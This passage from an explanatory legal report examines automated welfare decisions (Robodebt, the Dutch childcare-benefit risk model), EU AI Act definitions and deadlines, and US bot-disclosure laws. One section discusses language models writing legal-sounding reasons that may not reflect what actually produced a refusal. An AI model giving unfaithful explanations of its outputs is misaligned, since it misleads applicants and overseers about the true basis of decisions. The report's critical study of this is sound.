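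Outsiders took years to establish how the model worked, whereas Robodebt's averaging rule could be stated in a few sentences. A deputy ombudsman questioned the model's nationality indicator as early as 2013. In July 2020 the data-protection authority found that the indicator's use had been unlawful and discriminatory, and that month Toeslagen shut the model down for good because it did not meet EU data-protection requirements. After Amnesty published its report in October 2021, a member of parliament asked the government to release the system. The ministry sent more than 70 documents but said it couldn't share the model itself because nobody could easily turn it into readable text.

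The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data-protection authority, fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly because the model used nationality. The wider childcare-benefit scandal brought down the government. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën disclosed that Toeslagen had also passed risk scores to a team that assessed signs of abuse, contrary to what the ministry had told parliament four months earlier. The ministry was still examining whether to compensate people for the use of the model.

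### Can resemblance justify a refusal?

If a family had asked why Toeslagen selected it, the true answer would have been that its application resembled others that contained errors. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* that such an answer can't justify refusing a benefit. They examine a hypothetical system that scores US disability claims by the words in them and compares the result with past awards.

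In their example, a claimant needs 100 points to qualify. Evidence that the claimant can walk takes off 50 points, but only 25 if the file also shows that they use a walker and can cover no more than 300 feet. Up to this point, anyone can follow the reasoning and dispute it. A machine-learning system would then keep adjusting the deduction to fit past awards, perhaps taking off 20 points in one set of cases and 30 in another, with further exceptions inside each set. The score would reproduce past results more accurately, but it would become increasingly hard to state which fact about the claimant made them disabled or not under the statute.

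The argument depends on the difference between predicting a decision and giving grounds for it. A public body has to apply the law to the facts of a case and state its grounds so that the person can answer them. A similarity score shows that claims with certain features succeeded or failed in the past. It may well match the correct decision most of the time, but it doesn't show that the legal conditions are met in this case. It can also miss a condition. For example, someone in substantial paid work can't receive US disability benefits, however serious their illness, but a score based on medical conditions could still lead to approval.

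Pasquale and Malgieri still accept scoring, but only to grant urgent and obvious claims quickly. They cite a study of about 1.04 million disability applications in which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. The US Social Security Administration already fast-tracks some claims with software that looks for the names of certain grave diseases. Pasquale and Malgieri would allow scoring to extend such schemes, as an emergency exception outside the ordinary legal process, but would never let automation deny a claim that has crossed a low threshold of plausibility.

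Toeslagen could have answered that its model only chose which applications to check, and that staff then applied the legal conditions. This is a fair answer to the charge that people lost benefits because of a resemblance, but it doesn't address the months of delay, for which the score was the only reason.

Scripts can also make decisions without legal grounds, as Robodebt did for hundreds of thousands of people. Under the Act, a person's average income was no better a reason for a debt than their resemblance to other debtors would have been. But the error was easier to show, because a lawyer can compare the averaging rule with the Act and see the conflict, as lawyers did in 2014, before the scheme started. A table of weights contains no equivalent rule to compare with the Act, so the best available challenge is often to a single indicator, such as nationality, that the law forbids in any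 combination.

### When the system writes its own reasons

A language model can supply the missing sentence, but the reason it gives may not be why the claim was refused. Pasquale and Malgieri expect offices to be tempted to train one on past written decisions and have it write reasons for whatever score the classifier gives. In the housing case, the classifier would refuse the claim at 0.62, and the language model would write, in legal-sounding language, that March income was above the limit. The applicant would spend the appeal arguing about the back payment and never learn that the claim would have passed without the recent move.

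Pasquale and Malgieri object to this even if the model never invents a fact, because its text would imitate reasons that past officials gave and would have played no part in reaching the result. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees, arguing that courts could legitimately use AI-written reasons if they were indistinguishable from those of expert human judges. His test measures the quality of the text, so it suits reasons meant to persuade the reader but works poorly for reasons meant to show the applicant what to contest. Pasquale and Malgieri add that judges sometimes change their minds while writing an opinion, because they have to go back to the statute. If a tool drafts the support for their first impression, they lose that chance to reconsider.

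Pasquale and Malgieri discuss one real case, from Colombia, where a judge used ChatGPT to write part of an opinion about the right to health of a child diagnosed with autism. The case, reported in 2023, was controversial because of how the judge wrote the opinion, and Pasquale and Malgieri don't identify a mistake in the ruling. No language model used in decisions about people seems to have been investigated as thoroughly as Robodebt, so most of the evidence on how such models go wrong comes from experiments.

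The St. Louis experiment came closest to a real decision. In it, small models ranked the same homeless households very differently from one run to the next. If the city had offered housing from the top of such a list, a family's chances would have depended heavily on which run the office used. The family would have had nothing to correct, since their answers to the questionnaire were the same in every run.

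Stronger models are more consistent, but even small inconsistencies affect many people when an office handles thousands of files. If a benefits office's model were as inconsistent as GPT-5.4 was when it sorted research records twice, about 83 in every 1,000 claims would get a different answer on a second run. Deciding claims is a different task, so the office might see fewer changes or more. Priest's rewritten complaints showed that wording can also affect the answer. A tenant who writes clumsily could lose a close case that a neighbour with the same facts would win, and no one could tell from the two letters that the wording had made the difference.

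Reading the decision closely would not always expose this kind of mistake either, as the legal expert who checked the contradictory answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study found. A script's wrong decision usually leaves a trace, such as a false figure or a rule that conflicts with the law. But a language model's refusal can be well argued even when most other runs would have produced a different decision.

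An invented fact is easier to catch. Some of Priest's rewrites altered a fact, and an applicant could spot this by comparing the letter with the file, if the office lets them see it.

It is harder to establish whether a stated reason is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the verdict. *The Stability Trap* reports steady verdicts with varying reasoning, which gives some cause for doubt. If ten runs give the same verdict but several different reasons, those reasons can't each be a complete account of what produced it. They might still be partial accounts, or the same account in different words, so the finding doesn't prove them false.

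A more direct test is to change the fact that the reason mentions. The housing office could run the applicant's file 100 times as it stands and 100 times without the 600 back payment. If refusals fell from about 70 to almost none, the back payment was causing them. If they stayed near 70, the letter gave the wrong reason. Priest's experiment was a test of this general type, and it was encouraging that the systems responded far more strongly to relevant facts than to style. But those systems only chose or scored labels, so there were no written reasons to check. An office that sends out generated reasons would have to run such a test on its own files, because a single applicant has no way to do it.

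### How much of the harm comes from the kind of system?

Robodebt is also the best evidence for the opposing view, that the kind of system matters much less than how an organisation uses it. The department had compared tax records with benefit files for years before the scheme began. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't clear things up, required employers to give exact pay details. Officers also used averages, but only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average reflected what they earned.

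Robodebt kept the arithmetic and removed most of these checks. It sent as many notices in a week as the department had once reviewed files in a year. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff had run a manual version. They handled the cases themselves but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone didn't reply. People who received those debts were wronged in much the same way as later recipients, though far less of the process was automated.

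Much of the harm came from placing the burden of proof on the people accused of owing money. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some of their former employers had gone out of business. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to apply averaging to most people by default. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without any warning that the system would spread it over fortnights in which they hadn't worked. A classifier or a language model with the same default would also have produced unjust debts, because a failure to respond would still have counted as proof.

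Secrecy and a lack of human contact made things worse. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and the staff who designed the first letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would reply online. The department used flags that should have spared some vulnerable people or brought them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes the flags as inconsistently applied and often lapsed. Telling recipients that "a rule-based script" had assessed them would have been true but almost useless, while telling them "We divided your annual pay by 26" would have shown many of them exactly what had gone wrong.

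Human review doesn't guarantee a better outcome either. Dutch staff handled every case that the risk model selected, and families still lost benefits over missing papers and small unpaid sums. Rule-based or random selection would have sent different people into the same harsh procedure. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* likewise discusses Robodebt alongside Danish, French and Dutch systems as part of a single human-rights problem, whatever technique each uses.

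The old reviews, the manual version and the online system all relied on the same simple arithmetic, so comparing them shows how much procedure matters but not whether the kind of system matters too. Testing that would require comparing, say, a classifier and a script used under the same burden of proof on the same population. The Australian and Dutch schemes differed in too many other ways to provide that comparison.

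The kind of system did affect how the two cases could be put right. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that relied on averaging and refund or cancel them. The Dutch ministry had no single faulty step to look for, so it had to compare the selected families with the whole population to see who had been over-selected. With a language model, an office might have to decide every file again. For years, though, the Australian advantage did little good. Recipients who won at the tribunal had the argument that would eventually defeat the whole scheme, but hundreds of thousands of others with the same kind of debt never heard of it because the tribunal didn't publish its rulings.

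The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) responded to these failures with recommendations that apply to automation of every kind. Where departments automate decisions, it recommended giving people a clear route to review, disclosing the automation on departmental websites with a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission didn't ask departments to name the kind of system, but a department that explained its process properly would usually reveal it.

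## Where does the law already treat fixed rules and learned models differently?

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, takes a narrower approach than the Robodebt commission did. It covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, which leaves out much ordinary rule-based software. A claimant's rights under the Act can therefore depend on how the program that refused the claim was built.

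### The test of inference

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software runs on a machine, for example, and a program has enough autonomy if it produces a result by itself from figures a person typed in. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so a model that developers fitted once and froze can still be an AI system.

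Whether a system counts as AI under the Act depends mainly on whether it infers how to produce its outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This excludes the housing office's script, even though in everyday language it infers from an applicant's income that the claim fails. The European Commission therefore looks at how a system came to produce its outputs, including how its developers built it. An email filter counts as AI because a fitting procedure derived its criteria from messages that people had labelled as spam or not spam, even if it learns nothing new while sorting today's messages.

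The guidelines place four groups of software outside the definition:

- tools that improve mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with a hand-written formula;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

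The Act's definition of AI covers machine learning and also systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, including expert systems, so it is hard to say when a set of human-written rules becomes AI. Suppose the housing office's programmer writes the regulation as a fixed sequence of steps. A colleague stores the same regulation as separate statements, such as "a back payment belongs to the month in which it was due" and "income above 1,500 rules out the allowance". A general program called an inference engine then finds the statements that apply to a claim and combines them. Both versions refuse the same people, but under the guidelines, the first would probably count as basic data processing and the second as AI.

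The guidelines are inconsistent on this point. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They also list search methods among AI techniques but exclude the chess program, which works by searching through possible moves. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report traces the problem to recital 12, which excludes rules that only people wrote but includes expert systems, whose rules people also write. This distinction could make sense if people write an expert system's individual rules without specifying how they will combine in each case. But the guidelines don't define how much combining is enough. They call for each system to be assessed individually, and only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

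### The housing office's systems under the test

Two of the three systems are easy to classify. People wrote every step of the script, so the Act doesn't cover it, even if the programmer's treatment of back payments is unlawful. The language model is clearly an AI system, since the guidelines give models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning. It would still be one even if the office made its output fully repeatable.

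The classifier is harder to place, because it is a logistic regression. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve or speed up well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". A broad reading puts every regression model outside the Act, on the ground that regression can infer but doesn't go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines treat long use of a method as a sign that it falls within this exclusion, which would favour excluding lenders' long-established scores. Commentary in Data Protection Report on a draft with the same sentence predicted that the financial industry would welcome it.

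A narrower reading fits the text better. Regression is a type of model, not an optimisation method, though developers use optimisation to find its weights. On this reading, paragraph 42 excludes software that speeds up such calculations but not a model that scores people. The examples that follow the paragraph support this. One system approximates the physics of clouds to make weather forecasting faster, and another helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth.

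Other paragraphs conflict with the broad reading. Paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage of a system's life, but a fitting procedure set the housing classifier's weights. Paragraph 34 gives fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, and the office's developers built its classifier in much the same way.

The office could still argue that its model is too simple to count. The model's two facts divide past claims into four groups, and the office could replace the formula with the percentage of suspect claims in each group and get much the same results. That method is close to the guidelines' examples of simple prediction, such as always forecasting the historical average price. The French agency Cnaf would struggle to make this argument about its 17-variable model. Even if each variable had only two possible values, there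 would be $2^{17}$, or 131,072, groups, and many would contain few or no past cases.

The broad reading also fits badly with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. According to Data Protection Report, lenders commonly use regression for this, so excluding regression would leave many credit-scoring systems outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) didn't resolve the conflict. Its description of a credit score as a number, ranking or label that may draw on payment behaviour and income doesn't mention regression. It also says to check first whether a system is AI at all, and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for that. Until a court decides, a bank that relies on paragraph 42 is taking a legal risk.

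The housing allowance comes under another entry in Annex III, which covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's draft includes housing benefits and treats a system as high-risk even if it only flags suspicious applications for a caseworker, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. Toeslagen's risk model in the Netherlands flagged applications in this way, and Cnaf's scores also select files for checks. Yet Cnaf could use the broad reading of paragraph 42 to argue that its regression isn't an AI system.

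How a language model is used matters too. In the same draft, a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk. One that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is exempt, provided the caseworker reviews the information. An office can't escape the rules by dividing a system into parts, because the draft treats several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. In the hybrid housing system, the language model fills in a field that can decide the claim, so the office couldn't classify it as clerical help, even if a script performs the final comparison.

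### What the applicant would be entitled to learn

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, organisations that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system. The Act's preamble adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision it makes and the right to an explanation. Article 86 contains that right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

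| Housing office's system | Is it an AI system? | Do Articles 26(11) and 86 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Script with a fixed sequence of steps | No | No |
| Same rules in an inference engine | Probably | Yes, if it is AI |
| Classifier | Probably, but disputed | Yes, if it is AI |
| Language model | Yes | Yes |

The office's notice might read: "We used a high-risk AI system to assess your claim for housing allowance. You may ask us to explain its role." An applicant who knew the definition of an AI system could work out that the system was not a plain script, but not whether it was a classifier or a language model. The notice would therefore only partly disclose the system's type, at best. "High-risk" could also mislead the applicant, because it refers to the area where the office uses the system, not to how often it is wrong.

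An applicant who received no notice would learn even less. The office might have used a script, a regression model that it believes falls outside the definition, an AI tool that qualifies for an exemption, or an old system to which the duty doesn't yet apply. It might also have ignored the law.

Article 86 goes further and lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on an Annex III system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply to systems for critical infrastructure, and other laws can limit it. An office that used the classifier would presumably have to mention the applicant's recent move, because a letter that mentioned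 only their income would omit half of what produced the score.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to the supervising authority. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain. These are recommendations for future guidelines. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain an explanation, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require organisations to offer an explanation unprompted.

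Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already requires an explanation. The GDPR's rights on automated decisions don't depend on the technique, so they can also help someone refused by a fixed-rule script. Article 86 probably adds most when a caseworker decides on the basis of an AI system's output, because the GDPR's right to an explanation mainly covers decisions that software makes alone.

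### When these rights begin

The two articles have different start dates. Article 26(11) belongs to Chapter III, Section 3, which contains the duties of organisations that supply and use high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the Act, postponed the start of Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The lawmakers' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The housing office therefore has no duty under Article 26(11) to notify applicants until that date.

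The amendment did not change the start date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in Chapter IX, Section 4, on remedies. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended list of start dates, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for certain listed parts, and Article 86 is not one of them. The amending regulation did not change the article's wording either, and the recital that justifies the delay mentions only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Before the amendment, a consumer manual from Austria's social-affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the right, and that date is still formally correct.

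But it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 concerns decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the provision that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), doesn't apply until December 2027. The office could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until then. An applicant could reply that the list in Annex III already exists, and that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86 when they postponed Article 6(2).

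The amended Article 111(2) gives the office a stronger argument. It exempts high-risk systems already in use before "the date of application of Chapter III" from everything in the Act except the outright prohibitions, unless their design later changes significantly. If that date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, every system in use today predates it, and the exemption appears to cover Article 86. The phrase is ambiguous because parts of Chapter III began to apply earlier. Still, Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although it has formally applied since August 2026.

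Even then, older systems get more time. If the city keeps its classifier unchanged, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, because the Act sets that deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender has no equivalent deadline, so its unchanged credit model could stay outside these rules indefinitely. The European Parliament and Council also apply the exemption by type and model, so once a supplier has lawfully put one copy of a system into service before the cutoff, it can keep selling copies of the same design under the exemption.

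### Courts on systems that change their own criteria

The AI Act treats systems differently depending on where their criteria came from. Two earlier court rulings depended on whether the criteria could change without human approval, and both linked this to a person's ability to challenge the result.

The EU Court of Justice considered the directive on air passenger data in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under the directive, airlines send booking details to a national unit, which compares them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" to identify travellers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must then review each match individually. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these reviews cleared at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing.

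The Court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can alter the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that the opacity of AI technology might make it "impossible to understand the reason why a given program" had produced a match. Staff would then struggle to review the match, and travellers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court, in particular the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

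These reasons don't cover exactly the same systems. Neither clearly rules out the housing classifier, because its weights are fixed and anyone with the record can read them. A frozen neural network with millions of weights also has criteria fixed in advance, but it may be as opaque as the systems that worried the Court. It is therefore arguable whether a passenger-data unit could use such a network under the judgment.

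Authorities also have obligations when they use fixed criteria. The Court accepted that they need not reveal the criteria to a traveller during the administrative procedure. But the traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

The French Constitutional Council had made a similar distinction in June 2018. In decision 2018-765 DC, it upheld a law that allowed public bodies to base more individual decisions solely on an algorithm, because the law included safeguards. For instance, a decision had to mention the algorithm, and whoever heard an administrative appeal could not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council added that the body responsible must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it applied the algorithm to the person. A public body therefore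 can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

This prohibition is narrow. It doesn't cover Cnaf's score, because the score is not the sole basis of a decision about benefits. A similar prohibition in the Netherlands might not have stopped Toeslagen from using its risk model, because staff updated the model themselves. The requirement to explain would have been more of an obstacle, since the ministry later said nobody could easily turn the model into readable text.

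A language model rented from a supplier normally doesn't revise its own weights while an office uses it, but the supplier may replace it with a new version. If the housing office didn't notice the change, it could hardly claim to have validated it. Even if the version stayed fixed, the office would struggle to explain in detail why the model gave the back payment so much weight in one run, so the French requirement could still rule out basing a refusal solely on a language model.

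### Is it a mistake to exclude scripts?

The obvious objection to the AI Act's definition is that it would not have covered Robodebt, because Robodebt's averaging rule was basic data processing. Yet in its draft, the European Commission justifies classing benefits systems as high-risk partly because they might wrongly find people ineligible or single them out for inspection, and a script can do both.

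The exclusion also gives organisations a reason to describe their systems as simple. Suppose the housing office replaces its classifier with an equivalent single line of code. If an official took that line from the fitted model, a learning procedure produced the rule. The guidelines cover how a system is built, which suggests that the rule would still count as AI. If a caseworker had proposed the same line from experience, it would be a human-written rule and fall outside the Act. The code and the refusals would be identical in both cases, so only the office's records could show where the line came from. The supplier makes the initial assessment of whether the high-risk rules apply.

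The main reply is that other laws already cover scripts. A public body needs a legal basis for refusing a benefit whether a clerk, a script or a neural network applied the rule. The GDPR applies to personal data whatever technique is used to process it. Australian lawyers saw that averaging might be unlawful under existing law. The European Parliament and Council say the Act's high-risk requirements address risks inherent in AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. Some of these hardly arise with a short script, and requiring the same testing and documentation for every benefits spreadsheet as for a learned model would be excessive.

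This argument is weaker against telling people that a script was involved, because a notice takes much less work than an assessment of the whole system. Existing protection also has gaps. If a caseworker genuinely reviews a script's recommendation and then refuses the claim, the GDPR's special rules on fully automated decisions may not apply. Administrative law may still entitle the applicant to reasons, but Articles 26(11) and 86 would not apply. If the recommendation had come from a language model, both articles could apply once they take effect.

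An explanation under Article 86 would have helped people affected by Robodebt far more than a notice under Article 26(11), because an explanation of the decision's main elements would have had to disclose the income averaging.

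## Do bot-disclosure laws cover scripted bots as well as AI?

Some laws require businesses to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Whether that includes a scripted bot depends on each law's wording. Suppose a bank's website has a chat window called Sam that answers questions about loans. At first, Sam is a script that looks for keywords in a customer's message and sends a reply that the bank's staff wrote. The bank later replaces the script with a language model, but customers still see the same name and chat window.

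### California: any automated account, if the business means to deceive

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. The California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so both versions of Sam appear to be bots. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example of a bot. Many spam accounts would be exempt if scripted replies counted as the result of the people who wrote them, as the bank might argue.

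The conditions for breaking the law are much narrower. A business violates California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* only if it intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. If Sam describes the bank's loans accurately, a customer may wrongly think that Sam is a person, but the bank hasn't deceived them about the content. The bank probably doesn't have to tell them that Sam is a bot, whichever version of Sam it uses.

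Sampson and Van Eecke, two lawyers at Cooley, report in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the part of the law on sales has generally been read to include any customer-service bot. The definition allows that reading, but an enforcer would still have to prove intent. A cautious bank can avoid the question by disclosing that Sam is a bot, which protects it from liability. According to Epiq, the law gives individuals no right to sue, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A bill to amend the law passed one house of the state legislature in June 2025, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee held it back that August.

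### Utah: only "non-scripted" replies

In Utah, the bank's obligations change when it replaces the script with generative AI. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code § 13-2-12* (2024) defined generative AI as a system that is trained on data, interacts with a person and produces "non-scripted outputs" like those a human might write or say, with little or no human supervision. Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) explains that two bills then narrowed the law. The current text, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that the system must be designed to simulate human conversation. It keeps the word "non-scripted", which further amendments in 2026 left in place.

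The scripted Sam falls outside this definition, both because nobody trained it on data and because its replies are scripted. The language model falls within it. A hybrid system is harder to classify. One example is a system in which a language model works out what the customer wants and then selects one of 200 replies that the bank's lawyers approved. This system is trained on data and simulates conversation, but it probably falls outside the law because every sentence the customer reads is scripted.

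Even a bank that uses the language model has to disclose this only if a customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or with AI. But people in licensed or state-certified occupations must tell clients about generative AI at the start of any high-risk interaction, such as one in which the system collects health or financial data or gives legal advice.

When a customer asks whether they are dealing with a human or AI, the law requires the business to disclose that the customer is interacting with "generative artificial intelligence and not a human". Read literally, this means the answer must name the kind of system, which is unusually close to a duty to disclose the system's type. However, the law also protects a business from enforcement if its bot states clearly, at the start and throughout, that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an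 AI assistant. The bank can therefore use "I am not human" and never name the technology. The duty to answer also covers only questions about whether the other party is human or AI, so it doesn't help a customer who already knows that Sam is a machine and wants to know whether it follows a script.

### Maine: anything a customer might take for a person

Maine's law is worded to cover much more than the AI chatbots named in its title. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) defines an AI chatbot as a software application, web interface or computer program that simulates human conversation through text or sound. It prohibits businesses from using an AI chatbot or "any other computer technology" to trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human being, unless the business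 clearly notifies them that they are not.

Maine's law therefore covers both versions of Sam, and whether either needs a notice depends on the impression it makes. A scripted Sam with a first name, a photograph of a smiling employee and a typing indicator might well need one, while a language model in a box headed "Automated loan help" might not. Unlike California's bot law, Maine's doesn't require proof that the business intended to mislead anyone.

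In *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, CompliancePoint interprets the law as covering even pre-recorded messages and soundboards, on which a call-centre worker plays recorded phrases. CompliancePoint sells compliance services, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but the statute's wording supports that reading for recordings. The reading is more doubtful for soundboards, because a person chooses the phrases.

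### Companion chatbots

Most of the new state laws are about bots that people talk to for company. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve such laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is communicating with an AI system, not a human, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

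California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026, and Washington's law has a similar definition. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Washington's definition as requiring an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive" responses. A menu of fixed replies is unlikely to qualify. ELIZA, the script from the Turing tests, is a less clear case because its replies vary with what the user types.

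It is less clear whether Oregon's law covers scripted bots. Morgan Lewis (2026) summarises the Oregon and Washington laws as covering systems that use "artificial intelligence or algorithms" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Every script is an algorithm, so on that summary the laws could cover a scripted companion. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska extend to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", almost the same phrase as Maine's. But Tobey and colleagues describe all twelve laws as regulating AI systems, so a script would probably have to count as AI to be covered.

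These companion-chatbot laws are unlikely to help the bank's customer. All of them except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions, and a loan bot is unlikely to count as a companion under Hawaii's. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists customer service among the usual exemptions. The strictest notice requirements therefore apply to bots that people choose to use for company. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, and Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors.

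| Law | What brings a bot under it | What people must learn | Does it cover a scripted bot? | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Intent to deceive in a sale or election | That it is a bot | Yes | Up to $2,500 per violation | In force since 2019 |
| Utah | Generative AI in a consumer transaction, if the customer asks; high-risk use in licensed or certified work | That it is generative AI and not human, though "not human" is enough if stated throughout | No | Up to $2,500 per violation, and $5,000 for defying an order | In force; amended in 2025 and 2026 |
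| Maine | A reasonable consumer might take it for a person | That it is not a human being | Yes | Enforcement under the Unfair Trade Practices Act | In force since September 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot | That it is AI and not human | Probably not | Users can sue for damages | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbot | That it is AI and not human | Probably not | Users can sue; a court can triple damages, up to $25,000 | Starts in January 2027 |

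The figure for Washington comes from Mondaq. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that California's companion chatbot law lets users claim statutory damages, a sum set by law, without proving they lost that much.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order told the Commerce Department to list onerous ones, including laws that may force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections (White House, 2025). It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported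 in June that Commerce had still not published its list, so the FCC was waiting to start.

Other federal action has targeted different kinds of law. In August 2026, the Justice Department supported the AI company xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement against state laws that make companies alter the truthful outputs of their models, and named Colorado's AI Act as an example. The FTC's argument fits bot-disclosure laws poorly, because a notice that Sam is not human doesn't change Sam's answers about loans.

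Congress could override state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would do so, and in September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would do the same. If Congress passes something similar, whether a state's law survives could depend on its wording. Utah's law regulates generative AI by name and would be an obvious target. California's 2019 law regulates automated accounts and doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence" in its definition of a bot, so it might survive.

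### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market, which do not get the extra time that the Act gives older high-risk systems. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

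The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give its non-binding interpretation of the duty. Paragraph 30 excludes "simple non-AI automated response mechanisms", such as traditional out-of-office emails and "rule-based quick message answers". The scripted Sam fits the second example well. But Sam might count as AI if the bank stored its rules in an inference engine, because the exclusion depends on the Act's general definition of an AI system.

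Paragraph 30 also deals with services that mix AI-generated replies with "human-curated content". The AI-generated replies need disclosure, unless a person has properly reviewed them and sends them as the customer's main contact. If Sam answers five questions from a script and passes the sixth to a language model, the sixth answer needs a notice. In practice, the supplier would probably put one at the start of every chat. The hybrid Sam that selects approved replies is again hard to classify, because the customer is interacting with a system that contains AI, but no AI generated the sentences on the screen.

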